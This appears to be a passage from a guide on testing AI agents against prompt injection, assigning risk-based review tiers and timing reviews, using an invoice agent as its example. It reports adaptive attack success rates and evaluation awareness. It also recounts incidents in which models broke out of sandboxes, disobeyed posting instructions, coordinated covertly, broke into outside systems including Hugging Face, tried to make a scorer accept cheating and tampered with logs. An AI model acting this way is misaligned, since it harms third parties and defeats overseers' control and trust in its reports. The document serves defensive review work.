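A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence, sees what fails and revises the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, using several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero.

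One of the 12 defenses, Spotlighting, relies on markers around text. Its attack success rate was as low as 1% on a static test but rose above 95% under adaptive attack. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four separate detection filters still let through 71% of attacks.

On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The effort was not equal, since many people were compared with an algorithm, but the result suggests that passing an automated test is no substitute for testing by skilled people.

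These attackers had advantages that a criminal emailing the invoice agent would lack. They had large computing budgets, and when they attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken at all, not how hard it was, so a company can't use their percentages to estimate how often it will lose money. The results do show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a system can resist a determined attacker.

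*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and larger competition, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour in the contest. Indirect attacks, which are mostly what the invoice agent faces, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

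The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. Most agents broke their rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. The test was deliberately hard, since every attack in it had already worked on some model, and the models are now old. In the 2026 competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules had changed, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to measure progress, but attacks again succeeded against every model. Both competitions also found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will make its agent safer.

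### Results from 2026 system cards

The clearest recent demonstration is in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table shows the success rates with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The last column adds probes, detectors that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads.

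| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The models and scenarios were the same in the first two columns, but Opus 5 went from second best to worst. Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive because Shade had practised on the test scenarios, and it doubts that real attackers would have that advantage. That is fair, but the earlier version of Shade had practised on them too, so the practice doesn't explain the jump.

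The figures for Fable 5.1 also partly measure an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to it. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This puts the upper bound on its attack success rate at about 0.1%, but the filters determined which requests it answered, so those requests may not be typical. The invoice agent would probably trigger the rerouting less often than a coding agent does, but the company would have to test its own system to find out.

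Other tests in the same card give much lower figures. When Fable 5.1 operated a graphical interface, 2 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. On a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks from past competitions, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the figure was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Someone describing Fable 5.1 could therefore choose between accurate figures that differ by a factor of several hundred.

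As in the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic adds that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in production, which also depends on how often anyone attacks and what the agent can do.

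### Lower bounds and models that notice the test

A successful attack proves that the system can fail, but an attack may fail simply because the attacker was unskilled, badly equipped or short of time. Tests of what a model can do have the same limitation, so one test gives only a lower bound on capability.

A model's test score can be far below its ability, as in Anthropic's test for covert influence campaigns. The finished model refused to take part, so its score would have shown almost nothing about what it could do. Anthropic therefore tested a version with less training to refuse, which had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. Those scores are near the maximum, so the test can't measure how much further the ability goes. These limits matter most when a developer's safeguards depend on a capability threshold, as they do at OpenAI.

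Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the rules favoured the attacker. That seems too strong, because participants' limited skill and time lowered the attack success rate even as the rules raised it, and the Shade results show how much a better attacker can add.

Tests are also less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave more carefully than it would after deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "metagaming", in which the model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

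Developers can search a model's reasoning for such remarks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1, but they find only what the model writes down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A reviewer can't correct for this by adding a percentage point or two. The problem is probably smaller for tests of prompt injection, where the attacker fools the model, than for tests of whether an agent will overstep its authority. For the invoice agent, a simple precaution is to mix the forged emails into a normal day's email and avoid supplier names like "Test Company 4".

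Telling a model about a test can also make its bad behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their behaviour is therefore uncertain evidence of how they would treat a target they knew to be real. The cases are better evidence that testers can be wrong about their own test conditions. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained the fourth case.

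### What test conditions leave out

Most of these tests are short. The 2026 competition tested the agent over a single turn, as did the test in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded tasks from coding and personal agents. Neither test would catch an injected instruction that was saved in the invoice agent's notes and took effect three weeks later. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of model behaviour has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

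Results from one kind of work may not carry over to another. Opus 4.6 failed often in the graphical interface, but VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Changing the software around a model while keeping the tasks the same seems to matter less. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% of the time in one agent program and 12.5% in another. But that study also found that getting an agent to send confidential email to the wrong recipient was among the most effective attacks, succeeding up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2. This is a concern for the invoice agent, whose daily work is similar.

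A low attack success rate can also result from a model's limitations. In the same study, attacks on a smaller model, OSS-120B, succeeded less often than attacks on the GPT models because it could not handle enough text and missed the injected instructions. A company that chose it for its security might lose that protection if the next version can handle more text.

Testers can also make simple mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that in tests for earlier Anthropic system cards, the models' reasoning had been left on in runs labelled as having it off, because a default setting had changed. None of these success rates accounts for the clerk's approval, which needs a separate test.

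### What tests are good for

A successful attack is useful even if the test was artificial, because it gives the builder something to fix. In Anthropic's tests, its detectors cut the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. The results also showed that Fable 5.1's failures came from the older model that answered in its place, and Anthropic is now working on how its filters interact. If a forged email gets the invoice agent to reveal one supplier's prices, the builder can narrow the agent's access to the database instead of just blocking that email's wording. Nasr and colleagues think even the filters they broke have some value, because those filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

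Tests also let a company compare versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A company deciding whether to upgrade would want to know both. Even a static list of attacks is useful for such comparisons. Passing it proves little, but if attacks that used to fail begin to work, something has got worse.

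Such comparisons need the same attacker, scenarios and settings on both sides, and enough successful attacks to distinguish a real difference from chance. On the graphical interface, Opus 5 failed five times in 2,800 attempts and Fable 5.1 twice, a difference Anthropic rightly treats as noise. Comparisons between developers are less reliable. The Beam report warns that Shade learned its attacks against Claude models, so it may be less effective against others. The change in Opus 5's ranking is a reason for caution even when comparing one developer's models, because results from one attacker may not hold for another.

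### What a test report must state

Before relying on a test result, a reviewer should be able to find the following in the report:

- the exact system, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and any other model that may answer instead
- the attacker's goal, access and knowledge of the defences
- the attacker's skill, time and budget, and whether the attacker could adapt after failures
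- the number of separate scenarios and the attempts at each
- what counted as success and who or what judged it (Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, because automated judges can be fooled)
- which safeguards were on, ideally with results for both settings
- the raw counts for each scenario, as well as the average
- any sign that the model recognised the test
- what the testers left out, which faults they found, and whether they retested after the repairs

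A reviewer can learn little from "Attack success rate: 0%" without knowing how the test was done. For the invoice agent, a useful summary might state that two experienced testers spent a week on the version due to go live, knew its instructions, and revised their attacks as they went. They made five attempts at each of 60 scenarios, with every safeguard on except the clerk's approval, and checked the payment records themselves. No attempt caused a payment, but four extracted another supplier's prices, and the builder has since narrowed the database access without a retest. From this summary, the reviewer can put the upper bound on the success rate for causing a payment between 1% and 5%, depending on how alike the five attempts at each scenario were. That bound covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried. The reviewer should also ask for a retest of the price leak before anyone signs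 off.

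## How can the depth of review follow the risk?

A company with fifty AI systems and three security reviewers cannot give every system weeks of testing. It can sort the systems into review tiers and give all systems in the same tier the same depth of review. Assigning a tier is difficult because someone has to judge how dangerous a system is before anyone has reviewed it.

### What more review is worth

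A review pays for itself when it finds a serious flaw that would otherwise have caused a loss. The value of a deeper review is roughly

V = p × Δd × L

where p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, Δd is the increase in the chance of finding it, and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would cost $2 million, and a deeper review would raise the chance of finding it from 50% to 90%. That review is worth 0.05 × 0.40 × $2,000,000, or $40,000. If the flaw would cost only $200,000, the same review is worth $4,000.

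The $40,000 is the most the company should spend, and it should often spend much less. In this example, each percentage point of detection is worth $1,000. If the first $10,000 of extra work adds 30 points and the next $10,000 adds only 8, the company should stop after the first $10,000, because the second $10,000 would buy only $8,000 of protection.

The formula assumes that the flaw would certainly cause the loss and that the company fixes whatever the reviewers find. L should include losses to others, such as a supplier whose prices leak, or the company will review too little. A company might reasonably pay more than the formula suggests to avoid a loss that could bankrupt it.

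Nobody knows p or Δd with any precision for a new system. The possible loss is easier to estimate in advance, and it probably varies far more between systems. A tier is therefore a rough version of this calculation, made once for a whole class of systems. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on a meeting of experts in Oxford, defines tiers by expected harm and recommends that organisations specify the response to each tier beforehand. Specifying the response beforehand makes it harder for a team with a launch date to argue that its system needs less scrutiny.

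### Fixed triggers and the Rule of Two

The simplest way to assign a tier is a fixed trigger, a single fact that determines the tier regardless of anything else about the system. The trigger can be the field of use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for managing agents from design to retirement, places clinical AI and infrastructure control in a critical tier that requires formal safety analysis and independent red teaming. The trigger can also be the budget, which is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since a developer can connect an agent to a payment tool in an afternoon with little spending.

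Triggers that depend on what the system can do are more informative. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

Until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change data or systems or communicate externally. If the agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property also covers changes, such as making a payment, as well as external communication.

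The invoice agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it should not run unsupervised unless the company redesigns it to drop one. Meta gives the example of a coding agent inside a company's own infrastructure that has properties B and C. Its developers keep untrusted text out by filtering what it reads by author. The invoice agent can't do that because its job is to read strangers' emails, so the natural solution is to have a clerk start every payment.

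Failing the test is a good reason to raise a system's tier, but passing it is a bad reason to lower the tier, because the agent may still be risky. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. The Replit agent, for example, apparently needed only properties B and C to delete Lemkin's database.

### Scores that hide the danger

Adding up a system's ratings on several factors can hide a severe risk, even though scoring seems to offer finer distinctions. Suppose a reviewer rates an agent from 1 to 5 on seven factors, and it gets a 5 for its power to make irreversible payments and a 1 on the other six. Its total is 11 out of 35, close to the minimum of 7, so it looks low-risk even though it could empty a bank account. An assistant with a 2 on every factor would total 14 and rank as more dangerous.

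Addition goes wrong because it lets one factor compensate for another. Handling no personal data does nothing to make a fraudulent payment smaller.

One remedy is to let a single factor raise the tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate agents from 1 to 3 on twelve factors, and any 3 puts the agent in the top tier. Their example is a system that advises people who make clinical or financial decisions. Its average is only 1.42, but it goes into the top tier because it handles regulated data. (The framework also uses the average to separate the lower two tiers, but this never changes the result. An agent can only reach the required average of 1.5 if some factor scores at least 2, which is enough by itself for the middle tier.)

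This remedy can put too many systems in the upper tiers. Liu and colleagues apply their framework to seven typical kinds of agent and place four in the top tier and none in the lowest. Even an autocomplete tool for programmers is rated in the middle. The controls they suggest for the top tier include third-party validation and possibly board approval, which few companies could manage for more than half of their agents.

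The remedy also depends on honest ratings. Liu and colleagues score a typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, 1 for authority to act and 1 for reversibility. On their scale, an authority score of 1 means "read-only or advisory", while full authority to execute transactions scores 3. By that definition the agent belongs in the top tier, but they place it in the middle one. They call their scores illustrative and say that extensions would easily raise the agent's risk. Still, if the designers of a framework can under-rate a payment agent, a busy project team can too.

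Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a more elaborate score for banks:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the potential harm, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is a tool score, capped at 20, to which each tool adds between 0.5 (reading internal data) and 5 (an irreversible action such as a wire transfer). An overall score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the highest-risk tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

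The cap is designed for agents with many harmless tools, such as one that indexes a bank's logs and documents with 60 read-only tools. A simple sum of I × A and the uncapped tool score gives this agent 32, more than the 29 for an agent that values collateral. Under the new formula, the indexer scores 9.2 and drops to the lowest tier.

The formula has problems of its own, though. An agent with four wire-transfer tools also reaches the cap of 20, so it gets the same tool score as the indexer. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and R can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so the agent goes into the lowest tier however much harm it could do.

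Suppose the invoice agent's potential harm is 7, a clerk must approve each of its actions, and the agent has four tools, for looking up invoices (0.5), reading the mailbox (1), sending email (5) and making payments (5). Its score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 11.5 = 8.8, slightly lower than the indexer's. Narayanan and Nagaraj require prompt injection tests for the highest-risk tier but only checks on the pattern of outputs for the lowest, so the agent could go live before anyone had tested it with a forged email. The score that determines the depth of review shouldn't assume that the clerk's approval works, because the review should check that.

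### Capability thresholds

Frontier laboratories also assign models to tiers by capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) addresses severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. It defines three tiers for each of three risks. The table summarizes the definitions.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps no more than public resources do, or assists with known methods | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
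| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help in making known chemical or biological threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological one without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks at less than expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted cases | Does sustained work at expert level and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

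OpenAI still calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it has not settled on tiers for harmful manipulation. For weapons, Tier 2 compares the help a novice gets from a model with what the tools available in 2021 offered. The fixed date is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, every step could look small and no model would ever cross the threshold.

The depth of testing also increases with the apparent risk. OpenAI first runs a set of scalable evaluations on each model, with scores set in advance that may indicate a new tier. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, it also considers more expensive evidence, such as expert red teaming and outside evaluations. Because a test gives only a lower bound on capability, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out. Caputo and colleagues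 recommend a similar safety buffer near the boundary between tiers, made wider where measurement is less accurate and in the higher tiers.

Capability tiers make sense for harms that a model could help almost anyone cause. Even for those harms, Caputo and colleagues would prefer to estimate likelihood and severity, or to work from scenarios when that is impossible. They would treat capability alone as a last resort, because it leaves out who will use the model, what they will do with it and what happens if the safeguards fail.

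For a company that builds on a rented model, the model's tier is a poor guide to how deep the review should be. Even a weak model with the invoice agent's tools could misdirect $50,000 a day, while a Tier 3 model that only summarised public news for staff might do little harm. Capability matters more if the agent can run code or has broad permissions, because a more capable model can do more with an overlooked access right. The Hugging Face incident shows how far a capable agent can get.

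### The New South Wales framework

The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) has used both triggers and scores, and has changed its method twice since 2022. Its framework covers AI risk in general, including fairness and privacy as well as security, but assigning a tier involves the same problems as in a security review.

The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2022) had agencies rate their own projects on a five-point scale from very low to very high risk. Four officials shared responsibility for the rating, and no one could hold more than one role. An outside committee reviewed the self-assessment if the project cost more than $5 million, drew on a particular state fund, or had a residual risk of midrange or higher. In April 2024, the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) confirmed to the state parliament that the residual-risk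 trigger also applied to smaller projects.

A revision later that year narrowed the rule so that an agency went to the committee only if the residual risk was still high after all mitigations, according to Australian Government Architecture's *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework*. The revision also designated generative AI as higher risk, according to Digital NSW, the state's digital agency. NSW Government's *NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) added yes-or-no questions to flag elevated risk, such as whether the system operates autonomously or triggers real-world actions with more than a negligible effect. A midrange chatbot project could therefore raise more flags than before but avoid outside review.

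The old form was also slow. Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI told Digital NSW that it took upwards of 40 hours. If staff time costs $100 an hour, that is $4,000, which is all the deeper review in the earlier example was worth when the possible loss was $200,000. For a tool whose worst failure would cost $10,000, the same calculation gives $200, and the form would have cost twenty times as much. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* adds that assessments of this kind sometimes gave different results for similar uses. (CSIRO is Australia's national science agency and helped with the redesign.)

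Using residual risk as the trigger caused a more serious problem. Even an honest team that was optimistic about its safeguards could give itself a low rating and so avoid the outsiders who would have checked whether those safeguards worked.

The 2026 version starts with 16 questions in a spreadsheet, which Ward says take about 15 minutes. The spreadsheet calculates the risk level and lists mandatory checks, such as a privacy assessment or a cybersecurity review. It rates the use before counting mitigations, and a system rated high or critical goes to the committee. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services as an example of high risk, because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. In 2022, the state had listed a public-facing chatbot among its examples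 of midrange risk.

A deep dive follows the 16 questions, with further questions drawn from a bank of 349. Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a page since updated for the new version, describes the deep dive as optional but recommended. That seems lax for a system that has just received a high rating, although the mandatory checks and the committee remain.

### Intrinsic risk and design risk

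CSIRO divides the risks into two kinds. Intrinsic risks would exist whether a person, ordinary software or an AI system did the task, and depend on the purpose, how reversible the harm is and who might suffer it. Design risks come from choices about the system, such as its autonomy, its hosting, the data it processes and whether people can get a mistake corrected. For the invoice agent, the difficulty of recovering a wrong payment is an intrinsic risk, while the risk from letting it pay without a clerk is a design risk. Separating the two lets people who know the business judge whether to attempt a use at all, while technical staff work on making it safer.

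CSIRO defines intrinsic risk more narrowly than Ward, who uses the term for the risk before any safeguards. The 16 questions cover autonomy and data, which CSIRO counts as design, so an agency can still lower its rating by changing the system. That seems right if the change removes an ability altogether, but less so if the agency only promises that somebody will monitor the system. CSIRO's team did at least ask about the conditions that create risk, rather than whether agencies had used particular safeguards.

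Four layers of logic turn the answers into a rating. The first two look for intrinsic risks and for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no way to correct a mistake. The third is a safety net that looks for high risks the first two may have missed. The fourth adds up the points and compares its result with those of the other layers, so that a mismatch reveals an unusual case. The framework also lists 32 critical uses, including health diagnosis.

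This is better than simply adding up the factors or assigning the top tier whenever any one factor is high. A low total can't outweigh a dangerous combination, and the tool can account for factors that are serious only together.

The evidence that the logic works is limited. CSIRO tested it on more than 2,400 use cases, but only 20 were reference cases, whose risk level the team already knew. These came from real NSW projects, examples in the EU AI Act and recorded incidents. The other cases can reveal contradictions between the layers but can't show that a rating is correct. CSIRO says that the results matched expectations but gives no error rates. Even if all 20 reference cases were rated correctly, the error rate could be as high as 14%, according to the formula used earlier for clean tests. The more important error is giving a high-risk system a low rating. If seven of the 20 were high-risk,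 the logic could still miss up to 35% of such systems. Both figures assume that the reference cases resemble the rest, which is doubtful because the team chose them.

These tests also started from answers someone had already supplied, so they don't show whether two officials would answer the 16 questions the same way about the same system. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, agencies can no longer set their own requirements. That is an improvement, but agencies still choose the answers. Two teams could rate the same fifty systems separately and count the disagreements, which would take fairly little work.

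Rating systems before mitigations also means that the committee must spend time on systems that already have excellent safeguards. The change still seems right on balance, because referral no longer depends on the claims that the committee is supposed to check. It will take a while to have its full effect, because many of the old self-ratings will stand. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, agencies won't have to reassess existing systems unless their scope, risk or features have changed greatly.

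### A specimen scheme

A company could combine these methods in a simpler scheme than the NSW tool. In the scheme below, a system goes into the highest tier for which it meets at least one trigger.

| Tier | Triggers | Evidence | Reviewer | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | None of the triggers below | Inventory entry and export of permissions | Builder, with spot checks by the security team | The builder's manager |
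| 2. Moderate | Reads confidential data; changes internal records in ways the company can undo | Tier 1 evidence, plus a list of text sources, access tests, a log check and a fixed set of injection attacks | A member of the security team | Business owner |
| 3. High | Has all three Rule of Two properties; can do something irreversible that matters; could lose more than $250,000 before anyone notices | All ten review items, attacks by testers who adapt, a timed stop drill and a retest after repairs | Security staff with no part in the project, and specialist testers | A senior executive, advised by the governance committee |
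| 4. Critical | Could endanger lives, essential services or the company's survival | Tier 3 evidence, plus a safety case and independent red teaming | The Tier 3 reviewers and an outside reviewer | Chief executive or board |

The $250,000 figure is arbitrary, and each company would set its own. A small company with no critical uses could use only the first three tiers.

The loss trigger can use the "maximum completed effect" from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which is the most consequential thing an agent can do before it needs another independent decision. If the invoice agent can pay without approval, the effect is $50,000 a day until someone notices. If a clerk starts every payment, the worst completed effect is probably a reply that reveals another supplier's prices, because replies still go out without approval. A company that looked only at the payment tool would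 miss this.

The invoice agent belongs in Tier 3 on all three triggers. If the finance department would take 20 working days to notice the wrong payments, the possible loss is $1 million. Assume the same 5% chance of a flaw, and that a deeper review raises the chance of finding it by 40 percentage points. The deeper review is then worth up to $20,000, or 20 days of work at $1,000 a day. Two testers working for a week would use ten of those days, leaving ten for the remaining checks and the retest.

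The clerk's approval doesn't lower the tier for this review because nobody has tested it yet. Once a reviewer confirms that a safeguard works, the company could reasonably place the agent one tier lower at its next review. The company should be stricter about safeguards that depend on people's attention than about limits in code, since a clerk who was careful during the trial may not be careful a year later.

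A fixed list of evidence for each tier is rather inflexible. Caputo and colleagues describe an alternative for safeguards, a risk budget, which lets a company choose any mix of measures that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. They think fixed requirements might be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk. The same reasoning applies inside a company, so the table works best as a minimum, with reviewers free to spend any remaining time on whatever looks weakest.

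The main aim for Tier 1 is speed. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (2026) has a "LITE" version for low-risk trials and proofs of concept. A team must know that its trial is low-risk before using such a form, so somebody still has to check every system against the triggers first. This check should take only minutes if a permission export is available.

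### Wrong ratings

The person who fills in the form usually wants the system to go live. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their factors differently, and an uncertain builder will probably choose the more convenient interpretation. It helps to ask for facts that somebody else can check. For example, the form could ask whether the system's account can make payments, which the payment system's records will show, instead of whether the system is "high-impact", which a builder can judge too optimistically. The security team could search those records every month for accounts that belong to Tier 1 systems to catch the worst under-ratings without reading any forms.

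Unanswered questions should raise a system's review tier. Under the 2022 NSW framework, teams had to treat questions they couldn't answer as midrange risks, which at that time was high enough for outside review. This gave them a reason to find the answers. If unanswered questions count as low risk, teams can get approval faster by not looking for the answers.

Rating every system as high risk isn't a safe alternative. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. For example, an employee might run a system on a personal account, without any review, to avoid a three-week queue.

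Ratings can also go out of date under a compulsory scheme. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that the state's auditor found gaps in the tax agency's assessments of its automation and AI. Garnishee orders take money directly from a debtor's wages or bank account, and the agency had not revisited its assessments of the systems behind them since 2023.

### Splitting one system into several

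Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. A team could split an $8 million project into two $4 million projects to avoid a $5 million trigger. Triggers based on a system's abilities are harder to avoid this way, though not impossible.

Suppose the builder of the invoice agent replaces it with two agents. One reads suppliers' emails and writes a summary of each into a shared file. The other reads the file and makes the payments. An instruction hidden in an email can still reach the paying agent through the summary, even though that agent seems to have only two of Meta's three properties because it reads nothing directly from outside the company.

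Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any of its members. That rule wouldn't help if each agent alone had a moderate rating, because the danger comes from the combination. The company should rate the two agents together, as one system with all of their permissions. It should do the same whenever one system reads what another writes or the two share credentials.

Splitting a system into several agents can also improve its security. If ordinary code lets the email-reading agent pass on only the number of an unpaid invoice, instructions hidden in an email can't reach the other agents. The reviewer needs to look at what passes between the agents rather than how many there are.

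### Many small systems

The risks of small systems can also add up without anyone trying to avoid a threshold. Suppose a company has 200 agents, each of which could lose it at most $10,000. By the earlier calculation, a deeper review of each agent is worth $200, so they all go into Tier 1. That is reasonable if they fail independently. But if all 200 use the same mailbox connector, one flaw in it could cost $2 million, and a deeper review of the connector is worth $40,000. The Drift theft followed this pattern on a larger scale.

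The company should therefore review the connector separately and assign it a tier based on the total loss it could cause. The 200 agents can stay in Tier 1 as long as each uses the approved connector without changes.

Finding shared parts requires a record of what depends on what. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep theirs as a graph, with arrows from each agent to the agents that use its output. In their simulation of a bank with 17 agents, the agent that executes trades fails its tests. The method then blocks the six agents that rely on it, directly or through others, and leaves the other ten running. The bank is invented and the outcome follows from the rule they chose, so the simulation is weak evidence of how real failures spread. The graph would still help a real company decide how deeply to review each agent. For example, if eleven other agents act on a reporting tool's figures, the tool needs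 a deeper review than its own permissions would suggest.

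## When must the review happen, and when does an approval lapse?

A single review before public release comes too late for a powerful agent, because the agent can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. A release review would not have caught this, because OpenAI never intended to release the model.

An approval can also go out of date, because it covers the system the reviewers examined, with the tools, data and users it had then.

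### Warnings from staff use and training

OpenAI had an early warning about the long-running model it had to withdraw from limited internal use. In a test OpenAI describes, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up at the sandbox (the isolated computer they worked in), but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

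OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Some staff then regained access to the model. An incident should reopen a review in roughly this way, although replaying known failures gives only weak evidence that the safeguards will catch new ones.

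The more serious incident began in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note between agents to 12 May. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately, but one left a request for help on a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and replied, and they began using the service to exchange messages. By 26 May agents were also using it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.

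On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in the package service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

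The agents regained internet access the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into an account on another service and the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. They then turned to OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs after another alert on 19 July, 22 days after the first.

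### What outside investigators found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days on an investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents were on a message board, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026). Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

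This effort was pointless. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read the public version of the scoring program, which included a check that OpenAI's version did not. The agents had also been stuck on very hard problems. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A reviewer of such a test could usefully ask whether the tasks have solutions and what an agent can do if it finds none.

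Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to analyze only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert and most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, so the evidence on those comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Why the later gates would not have helped

The evaluation was itself a risky use of the models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. This is a sound way to test capability, but it meant that the most dangerous configuration ran before any decision to deploy. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails the company uses in production would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but it applied them only at a later stage.

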